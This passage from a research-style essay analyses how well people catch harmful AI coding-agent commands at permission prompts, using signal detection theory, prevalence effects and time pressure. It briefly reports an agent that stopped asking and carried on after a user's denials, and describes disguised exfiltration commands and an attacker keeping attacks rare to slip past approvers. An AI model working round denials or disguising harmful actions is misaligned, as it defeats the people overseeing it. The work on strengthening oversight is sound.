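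The estimate is fragile because the two rates come from different people in different settings. The hit rate describes paid testers with nothing to lose. The denial rate describes people working on their own projects, many of whom have already told the agent to stop asking about certain commands, which changes the mix of prompts that remain. Some field denials will also have nothing to do with harm, as when a user simply changes their mind about what the agent should do next. The testers' own false-alarm rate could have been quite different, and the estimate of d′ depends on it strongly:

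| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% (recent field figure) | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 7% (earlier field figure) | 0.38 | 1.29 |

Sensitivity (d′) triples from the bottom row to the top, while the criterion stays well above zero in every row. The testers would have had to deny 86% of harmless commands to show no bias towards approving. The evidence for a high criterion is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of d′.

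A high criterion may still be the right one. With a d′ of 0.78, a criterion of 1.49 is optimal when β* is about 3.2, as it would be if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm and about one request in 320 were harmful.

### The commands that people miss

Wauters's game gives far more detail about which requests get past people. The player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock, losing points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. Wauters analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them.

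The average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat they met, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others caught every threat partly because they blocked so many commands. Seven percent of players approved every prompt.

How often players missed a threat depended on its type.

| Type of threat | Examples | Missed |
|---|---|---|
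| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled job, altering Git's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server, installing a package whose name imitates a real one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Displaying the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players approved `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a routine tool that measures a program's files, but the script it runs also sent the results to an outside address. `npm test` in the first section poses the same difficulty, but here the game printed the script's contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt, so players could have seen the problem without opening a file. Across three threats of this kind, players missed the attack 52.5% of the time, compared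 with 28.4% for other attacks that send data out or run outside code.

A similar pattern appeared when people checked finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. They were judging results rather than proposed actions, so their misses can't be combined with the others, but they too relied on outward signs of trouble.

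Players of the game also blocked many harmless commands that looked alarming:

| Harmless command | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Pointing the package manager at a company's internal server | 59% |
| Deleting a project's build output, `rm -rf dist/` | 45% |
| Stopping whatever program is using a network port | 43% |

Players blocked the harmful `npm run analyze` only 35% of the time, while they blocked the harmless `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. On a test of just those two requests, d′ would be z(35.3%) − z(45%) = −0.25, which is worse than guessing. Lowering the cut-off for blocking can't fix this, because a cut-off low enough for most players to block the script would also make them block even more deletions of build output. The evidence players see has to change, for instance by making the script's contents more prominent than its name.

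Wauters singled out these three harmless commands because players often blocked them, and gives no overall false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated for the whole game. But the players may not have been any more perceptive than Anthropic's testers. At the same d′ of 0.78, a person who catches 66% of threats will also deny 36% of harmless commands, which is believable for players who blocked some safe commands about half the time. The whole gap between 14% and 66% could therefore come from a lower cut-off. The players had good reason to lower theirs, since they had come to look for threats and a third of the commands were threats.

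Any hit rate depends on how someone classifies ambiguous actions. In the game, players approved one such command, `cat ~/.zshrc`, 45.9% of the time. It displays a file of personal settings where some developers keep passwords for online services, so whether the request is harmful depends on what that person's file contains. Disagreements about how to classify actions are common. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

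### An experiment with both error rates

In Yan's experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an assistant that sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and tidied up their travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those goals, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. If we count overreach as harmful and required actions as harmless, we can calculate how often people rejected each kind.

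Participants worked under one of three arrangements. The first group, of 34 people, approved or denied every action. For the second group, of 44, a language model had already approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten on, including all the overreach. The 35 people in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these four kinds ran automatically. Yan's counts and completion rates imply the following values:

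| Arrangement | Overreach blocked (H) | Required actions blocked (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 22 of 374 (5.9%) | 1.81 | 0.66 |
| Model decides first (prompts shown to people) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 15 of 132 (11.4%) | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| Person sets rules first (prompts and automatic decisions) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | At least 11 of 385 (2.9%) | At most 1.64 | At most 1.08 |

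People who decided every action told overreach from acceptable actions much better than chance and, by a rough estimate, much better than Anthropic's testers did. The descriptions were in plain language and participants knew the assistant's task, whereas a shell command can be hard to interpret even for a programmer. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action. They still leaned towards approving, with a criterion of 0.66. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion for a day on which 7 of 18 actions were overreach would have been 0.25.

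The second group's lower d′ does not mean that its members were worse judges, because the model had already approved the eight easiest harmless actions. The three left for people to judge were binning a promotional email, booking the ride and deleting a duplicate file. All three involve spending or deleting, as did some of the overreach. When the model's approvals are included, only 3.1% of required actions did not go ahead, and the combined d′ of the people and the model was 1.96. A filter can therefore make the whole system better at separating harmful from harmless requests while lowering the approver's own score.

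The filter also made overreach much more common, raising it to seven in ten prompts. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion would have fallen to −0.65, meaning that people would deny any action that didn't look clearly fine. The second group's criterion was 0.55, barely lower than the first group's. They had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, but not how common overreach was among the prompts.

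Of the three arrangements, setting rules in advance let the most overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, where they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked another 31. After adjusting for the order and type of actions, Yan estimates that the third group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points below the first group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. It was also 14.5 points below the second group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

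This looks more like a shift towards approving than a loss of sensitivity. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the fairest comparison uses the 16 members who joined while assignment was still random. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the first group, and 3.8 points fewer required actions. Applying those differences to the first group's rates gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 1.2, but 16 people are too few to settle the matter. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangers, but the experiment did not test why they approved more. Participants rated their sense of control highly under all three arrangements.

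In some of Yan's misses, people may have noticed the overreach and approved it anyway. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Leaving out that one action raises the group's hit rate to 68% and its d′ to about 2.0. People also changed their minds. Members of the rule-setting group had said the assistant should never take certain actions on its own, but when 56 of these overreach actions later reached them as prompts, they approved 24. An approver who knows that travel insurance was not part of the task may buy it anyway, and this counts as a miss only because Yan's labels are based on the task rather than the person's wishes. The insurance was also imaginary, which made it easier to accept.

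### Stopping an agent without noticing the problem

A person can also avoid harm without recognising it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others by watching recorded videos. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

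Averaged over the 16 kinds of manipulation, people avoided 72% when working alone and about 85% when supervising. The change varied a good deal:

| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already chosen against the user's interest | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Demands for unnecessary personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
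| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 kinds, but their figures show an improvement for 10, no change for 4 and a decline for 2. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so a few individuals could account for most of the differences.

Supervisors did better than when they worked alone, even though they more often reported seeing no manipulation (66% of cases, against 59%). Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never saw the misleading claims attached to the others. Supervisors often avoided being manipulated because they were ready to stop the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. In signal detection terms, they had a low criterion. They may have been no more sensitive to manipulation, and might have stopped tasks on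 honest websites just as often. Every task in the study included manipulation, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

The 85% is not a hit rate either, because the agent avoided some manipulations without help. When Operator asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants nearly always examined the action and confirmed it. Participants who stopped the agent mostly did so while watching it work, and an approver who sees only occasional prompts has fewer chances to intervene.

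### Requests that get little or no scrutiny

The figures so far apply only when the person sees the request, and many users let the agent take some actions without asking. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some Bash commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or another programming language, which in practice permits almost any action. 62% of users had either told the agent to stop asking about a Bash command or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

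For requests that never produce a prompt, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero, as if the cut-off were infinitely high. If harmful requests were spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, a hit rate of 13.6% at the prompt would mean that people stopped about 10% of harmful requests overall. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour at OpenAI, where some users switched off Codex's restrictions and a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". They attribute this to frustration with the prompts, which suggests that people give blanket permission partly because of false alarms, or at least because they are asked about too many harmless things.

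Two surveys from late 2026 asked developers about the prompts they do see. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
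| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often do so for at least one type.

Both surveys suggest that people check requests more carefully when they look risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. This habit is sensible when a request's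 appearance is a good guide to its danger, but it offers no protection against a command like `npm run analyze`, which looks like the requests that people skim.

People may also overestimate their own caution. About 62% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, yet players of Wauters's game approved 35% of the commands that went beyond the task, including ones that display password files. The comparison is loose, because the players were different people and were working against a clock. Still, it is a reason not to treat the "47.7% read carefully" figure as the share of people who would notice a dangerous command.

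Caring about safety in general does not seem to make developers more careful when they approve agent actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who did not). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether knowing about incidents changes anyone's behaviour.

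Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of an agent's code changes, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to production systems. These developers may simply be careful people, but the result also fits the idea that approvers do better when they have something concrete to check.

Even a correct denial may not prevent the harm. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code's agent also looks for another route, often a safer one, when the classifier blocks an action. But a denial stops only the requested action, so even after a hit, the agent may still cause the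 same harm through an action that is harder to recognise as harmful or that needs no approval.

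## What happens when harmful requests are rare?

Most approval prompts are probably harmless, so an approver may answer hundreds between harmful requests. When the things people are searching for are rare, people miss a larger share of them, even if the things are no harder to recognise. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

### Looking for rare objects in bags

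The best-known demonstration is Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. People with no screening experience looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that false alarms fell as misses rose. We would expect this if people had become more reluctant to report a tool, rather than worse at recognising one. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their cut-off moved by z(93%) − z(70%), or about 0.95 standard deviations.

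Some shift of this kind is sensible, since the best cut-off rises as targets become rarer. With a d′ of 3, an ideal observer who weighted misses and false alarms equally would have moved the cut-off even further, by about 1.5 standard deviations. But missing a bomb or a stolen password is worse than raising a false alarm.

Professionals miss rare targets too. Wolfe describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same cases to the hospital's normal workflow over many months. In North American screening, three or four women in every thousand have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the workflow, more than double their miss rate when half the cases showed cancer. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

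### Two thresholds

Someone searching a bag has to decide whether each item they inspect is a target, and also when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence affected people's criterion and the time they took to answer "no target", but not d′ or the time they took to report a target. They proposed that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before calling an item a target and also give up sooner, because their "quitting threshold" is lower. A person can therefore miss a gun because they look at it and dismiss it, or because they stop searching before they look at it.

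The second kind of miss can be much more common. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study in which targets appeared on 10% of trials. In 76% of the misses, people had never inspected the target.

Becker and colleagues doubted that early quitting was the cause. They asked people to look for a letter among similar shapes, either in still displays or in shapes that drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. The moving version had no "no target" button, so people had no separate search to abandon. Reducing target prevalence from 40% to 10% had about the same effect in both versions. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity instead raises an "activation threshold", which is roughly how promising an item must seem before people examine it more closely.

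An approver's equivalent of an uninspected item is an unread line in a long command, or a whole prompt they don't read. Suppose the balanced approver from earlier, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, starts approving half of all prompts without reading them. The hit rate falls to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, so d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.03 and c rises from 0 to 0.77. The approver appears less perceptive and more lenient, although they judge the prompts they read exactly as before.

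Some misses may happen because people press the wrong button in haste. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), argue that people who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and that they miss far fewer targets when they can correct an answer. Later experiments found that people still miss some kinds of rare target when they can make corrections, so haste doesn't explain every miss. Haste could still matter for approval prompts, because an agent usually runs the command as soon as the approver clicks Yes.

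### How large and how general is the effect?

The fullest summary of this research is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), which statistically combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). In these studies "yes" means that a target is present, which corresponds to denying a request, so a higher criterion again means leaning towards approval.

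| Quantity | Average effect (g), medium minus low prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The negative sign for the criterion means that it was higher when targets were rare. Hedges' g divides a difference by how much scores vary between people, so −1.80 is a very large effect but does not mean that c changed by 1.80. The interval for sensitivity includes zero, so there was no reliable change.

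The direction of the criterion shift is about as secure as any finding in this field. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study would probably find an effect between −3.50 and −0.10, a wide but entirely negative range. The average size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons, so the true average could well be smaller than 1.80.

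The criterion shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right (by 0.97 on the same scale, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86). This is modest evidence on its own, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses and about one should reach significance by chance. The result is more convincing alongside the experiments described below, which gave feedback to only some people.

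Professionals and novices did not differ significantly, and neither did studies with and without time limits. Expertise may still make a difference. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical professionals and novices both became more conservative in identifying abnormal blood cells as those cells became rarer, but the professionals shifted less.

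This study also shows how far people fall short of the ideal shift. Lyu and colleagues reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% and told people after each answer whether it was right. Their statistical model implies the following averages:

| | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 20% | Best criterion at 20% if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | −0.04 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
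| Professionals | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

Both groups missed abnormal cells more often when these became rare, yet given the base rate alone, they should have reported even fewer cells as abnormal. So a low-prevalence effect does not by itself show that people say "no" too often. That also depends on how bad they consider a miss to be.

### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the simplest, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would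 become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

Their last study looks much more like an approval prompt. Eighty-four students acted as ethics reviewers and pressed "approve" or "reject" for 240 short research proposals. The researchers classed each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical based on earlier scores from online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

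This is equivalent to an approver's cut-off moving towards denying, at least for borderline requests. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because questions such as whether a proposal is acceptable have no objectively correct answer.

Feedback explains much of the conflict between the two effects. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge the coloured dots with and without feedback while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue and even rejected some that were plainly blue, whereas without it they called more dots blue. d′ hardly changed in either case.

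Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but that what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people notice that they are answering "blue" less often, suspect that their standards have become too strict, and start to count more dots as blue. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are few blue dots left to miss, and become more reluctant to answer "blue". People who had the feedback session first kept their conservative criterion when the feedback stopped.

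A similar pattern appears in visual search. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches for a letter T among Ls when a T was present in 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. Among the 98 people without feedback, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms rose.

Category widening seems to be the less robust of the two effects. In the blood-cell study, neither novices nor professionals reliably changed their criterion without feedback. The low-prevalence effect doesn't always require feedback, since Becker and colleagues gave none and still found it. The radiologists also missed more cancers in ordinary screening, where they get partial feedback at best. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think this is because clinicians already know that cancer is rare. In other experiments they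 cite, telling people the prevalence was enough to produce the effect.

### Which effect should we expect in approvers?

Approvers seldom learn that they approved something harmful. A command that copies a file to a stranger's server can finish without any visible sign of trouble, and people may discover the damage months later or never. If approvers got no feedback at all, the dot experiments suggest they might become stricter as harmful requests became rarer, or at least no more lenient.

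Approvers get some feedback, but it is lopsided. After almost every approval, the work carries on and nothing bad appears to happen, so a miss looks the same as a correct approval. A false alarm is easier to notice because it blocks a useful action, and the agent stops or has to find another way. Caruso and colleagues suggest that frequent confirmation of correct "no" answers makes people so conservative about answering "yes" in the laboratory. Approvers get similar confirmation even when they wrongly approve a harmful action.

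Experiments with false feedback fit this argument. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told people they had missed targets when there had been none, and people then reported targets more readily. Approvers ordinarily don't find out about their real misses, which should have the opposite effect and make them more lenient. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on approval prompts.

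Approvers also start with an expectation of how often requests are harmful. A developer who has used a coding agent for months has good reason to believe that nearly all of its commands are harmless. In the blood-cell study, professionals leaned towards calling cells normal before they had received any feedback, even though half the cells were abnormal. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they had brought this expectation from work in which abnormal cells are less common.

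Levari's students, by contrast, began with a session in which many items were targets, which gave them a rough idea of how often to say "blue" or "reject". Most users of an agent will never have been through a period when a third of its requests were harmful, so they have no higher rate of denials to try to maintain.

The low-prevalence effect seems to apply better than concept change to plainly harmful requests. Concept change is more plausible where there is no clear standard, such as on whether an assistant may phone an airport without being asked. A user might start to object to such calls as agents stopped proposing worse things. The same user could still approve a disguised password theft, because catching it depends on noticing the evidence, not on how broadly they define overreach.

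Yan's experiment comes closest to testing this with agents. The criterion barely differed between a group that saw 39% overreach prompts and one that saw 70%. This resembles the blood-cell results without feedback, but the two groups also saw different harmless requests, and both rates are far higher than an approver is likely to see in practice.

### Better filters and rarer attacks

An automated filter that blocks most attacks makes the remaining ones rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied how this could affect people who handle email. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved messages with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails.

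Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% prevalence. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so each tenfold drop in prevalence lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At 1%, each participant encountered only three attacks, so the result describes the group much better than it describes any individual.

Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes more attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss the rest. They also consider that an attacker could exploit this by deliberately keeping attacks rare. For example, an attacker who controlled a web page that an AI agent reads could let the agent propose many ordinary actions before triggering a harmful one.

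Despite the paradox, a filter can still make people safer overall. Suppose approvers face 1,000 harmful requests without a filter and catch 66% of them, the rate in Wauters's game, so 340 get through. A filter that blocks 89%, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's test, would leave 110. Even if the approvers then approved all 110, fewer harmful actions would go ahead than without the filter. In general, a filter can't increase the total number of misses if it blocks at least as large a share of harmful requests as the approvers caught without it.

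An employer could overestimate how much the approvers add. Assuming that they would still catch 66% of the remaining 110, the employer would expect 37 to get through. If their hit rate had dropped to 30%, 77 would get through. The remaining requests may also be harder to recognise, since Anthropic's testers and classifier tended to miss the same commands.

Filters don't always make harmful requests rarer among the prompts a person sees. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful:

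| What the filter does | Harmful requests among the prompts that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Blocks 9 of the harmful requests | 1 of 991 (0.1%) |
| Approves 900 of the harmless requests automatically | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Claude Code lets most read-only commands run without a prompt, which is an example of the last kind. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, provided approvers, unlike Yan's participants, realise how much the mix of requests has changed.

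### From pictures and emails to commands

The effect could be weaker for approval prompts than for bags of overlapping objects. Many commands are one line long, so approvers have little to search and save little time by quitting early. They can usually take as long as they like, and a harmful command often contains a word, such as "delete", that a careful reader will recognise.

However, the effect does not depend on search. When blood cells or coloured dots appeared one at a time, people still became more conservative if they had feedback. In *You shall not pass* (2020), Weatherford and colleagues asked people to check whether a face matched the photograph on an identity card, which is close to an approver's job because the answer is to accept or refuse. They report that the frequency of fake cards affected people's criterion but not their d′. When fakes were rare, people leaned further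 towards approval. Weatherford and colleagues call this a more *liberal* criterion because "yes" in their study means that the faces match.

Approvers may not notice a rare request just because it is dangerous. Zsido, Hout and colleagues, in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024), found that people missed rare threatening targets in the same way as other rare targets. The targets were pictures on a screen, which can't hurt anyone, so a command that might wipe a person's own disk could hold their attention better.

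Sawyer and Hancock's email task is the closest match to approving agent actions, because in both cases people read text that an attacker may have tried to make look routine. But an office worker knows what an ordinary email looks like, while an approver may not know what a command does. Less sensitive approvers have reason to rely more on the base rate, so the prevalence effect might be larger for obscure commands than for emails.

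Harmful requests also come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than harmful requests overall. Mitroff and Biggs studied how well players of a baggage-screening game spotted 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, experience with stopping careless deletions might not prepare an approver for a package with a misspelled name, which they may never have seen.

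Telling approvers how rare harm is, or warning them that it is more common than they think, may have limited effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) review the evidence in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* and call it inconclusive. In two of the studies they cite, people relied mainly on the prevalence they had experienced rather than on cues about how likely a target was.

### Why tests with many threats overstate the catch rate

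The hit rates were 66% in Wauters's game and 60% in Yan's experiment, and in both, a third or more of the requests were harmful. These rates would hold at 1 harmful request in 1,000 only if people kept the same cut-off, and research on prevalence gives strong reasons to think many would not.

We can estimate how much this matters without knowing anyone's d′. If sensitivity stays the same and the cut-off moves by some number of standard deviations, the new hit rate depends only on the old one and the size of the move:

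new H = Φ(z(old H) − shift)

| Shift of the cut-off towards approving | Hit rate starting from 66% (game) | Hit rate starting from 60% (Yan) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 40% |
| 0.95 (as in the bag search, from 50% to 1%) | 30% | 24% |
| 2.02 (as between common and ultra-rare items in the baggage game) | 5% | 4% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. A drop from a third to 1% is slightly smaller than one from half to 1%, and the calculation in the last row leaves out any extra difficulty in recognising ultra-rare items. Approvers without clear feedback might also shift less. But approvers with a hit rate of 66% in a test where threats are common could still have a very low hit rate in ordinary use.

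The drop from 66% in the game to 13.6% in Anthropic's coding study, where each session had only one dangerous command, corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. That is between the last two rows, so rarity could explain much or even all of the drop, though the testers also had little to lose.

It is also unclear how much the effect grows as prevalence falls below 1%. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence in percentage points. If that pattern holds, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would add only about 0.05 to g, which is negligible. Under Sawyer and Hancock's logarithmic pattern, the same fall would reduce accuracy as much as the fall from 10% to 1%. The two patterns are hard to tell apart in most of the existing data because the low-prevalence conditions cluster between 2% and 5%, but the results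 for ultra-rare items favour the logarithmic pattern.

Testing this with approvers would take a lot of their time. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a researcher needs about 20,000 prompts to observe responses to 20 harmful ones. Yan's participants spent eight seconds on each action, and at that rate 20,000 prompts would take about 44 hours of continuous work.

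## What does time pressure do to the decision?

Time pressure can come from a deadline on each decision, as in Wauters's timed game, or from a hurry to finish the work the agent is helping with, such as a bug fix due by five o'clock. In the second case, the approver can take as long as they like over a prompt. The two kinds of pressure affect the decision differently.

A deadline on each prompt limits how much of it the approver can read. Someone hurrying to finish a piece of work can still spend a minute on one command and a second on the next, but every delay carries a larger penalty for them, including the delay from a false alarm. If the penalty for a false alarm doubles and nothing else changes, ln β* rises by 0.69, and an approver with a d′ of 2 should move the criterion 0.35 towards approving. So some of a busy approver's leniency may be a sensible response to the larger penalty. The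 same person will probably also read less of each prompt, which makes their judgement worse.

A deadline on each prompt also requires a rule for prompts that nobody answers in time. Suppose the balanced approver (80% hits, 20% false alarms) runs out of time on a fifth of prompts, harmful and harmless alike:

| Unanswered prompts count as | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 84% | 36% | 1.35 | −0.32 |
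| Approved | 64% | 16% | 1.35 | 0.32 |

The same approver, behaving the same way, looks suspicious if a missing answer counts as a no and lenient if it counts as a yes. Any experiment with a deadline has this problem if it counts missing answers as either.

### Evidence that builds up over time

The two-curve picture treats the evidence from a prompt as a single number, so it can't represent an approver who answers before they have finished reading. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, adds time. It represents the evidence so far as a marker on a line between an "approve" boundary and a "deny" boundary. As the approver reads, the marker moves on average towards "deny" if the request is harmful and towards "approve" if it is harmless, with random noise shifting it in both directions. The approver answers when the marker reaches a boundary.

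The marker's average speed, called the drift, is higher when the evidence is clearer or the approver is better at reading it. The starting point represents any lean towards one answer before reading begins, and the distance between the boundaries represents caution. Time pressure brings the boundaries closer together, so the approver answers sooner but on less evidence and with more mistakes, a pattern called the speed–accuracy trade-off.

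To calculate the two rates, put the "deny" boundary at a and the "approve" boundary at −a, and start the marker at a distance s towards "approve". Let the drift be v for harmful requests and −v for harmless ones, and set the noise to 1, which means that random jolts alone would spread the marker's position by one standard deviation after one unit of time. The chances of reaching "deny" first are

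H = (1 − e^(−2v(a − s)))/(1 − e^(−4va))

F = (e^(2v(a − s)) − 1)/(e^(4va) − 1)

Take a drift of 1 and a starting point 0.25 towards "approve". With the boundaries at ±1, H is 0.777/0.982, or 79%, and F is 3.48/53.6, or 6.5%. Now let the same approver hurry, which moves the boundaries to ±0.5:

| | Boundaries at ±1 | Boundaries at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 79% | 46% |
| False-alarm rate F | 6.5% | 10% |
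| Measured d′ | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Measured c | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Average time on a harmless request | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Time pressure makes the approver seem half as perceptive and twice as lenient, even though the evidence in the prompts is as clear as before and the approver's starting bias is the same. Measured d′ falls because a short run of noise can now carry the marker to the wrong boundary. The criterion rises because a head start of 0.25 covers a quarter of the distance to a boundary at 1, but half the distance to a boundary at 0.5.

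Time pressure does not always shift the criterion. If the approver had started midway between the boundaries, d′ would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.2 and c would have stayed at zero. If the head start had shrunk in proportion to the boundaries, to 0.125, c would have barely changed, at 0.33. The model therefore predicts that measured sensitivity will fall whenever people lower their caution, but that they will shift towards approving only if they already have a head start in that direction and keep all of it when they hurry.

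A strong enough lean can make reading pointless. In the example, if the boundaries moved in to ±0.25, the marker would start on the "approve" boundary and the approver would approve every prompt unread. With a drift of 1, the ideal head start is half of ln β*. For the earlier case of 1 harmful request in 1,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that is 1.15, which is past a boundary at 1. For reading to affect the answer, the approver would need wider boundaries, which take more patience.

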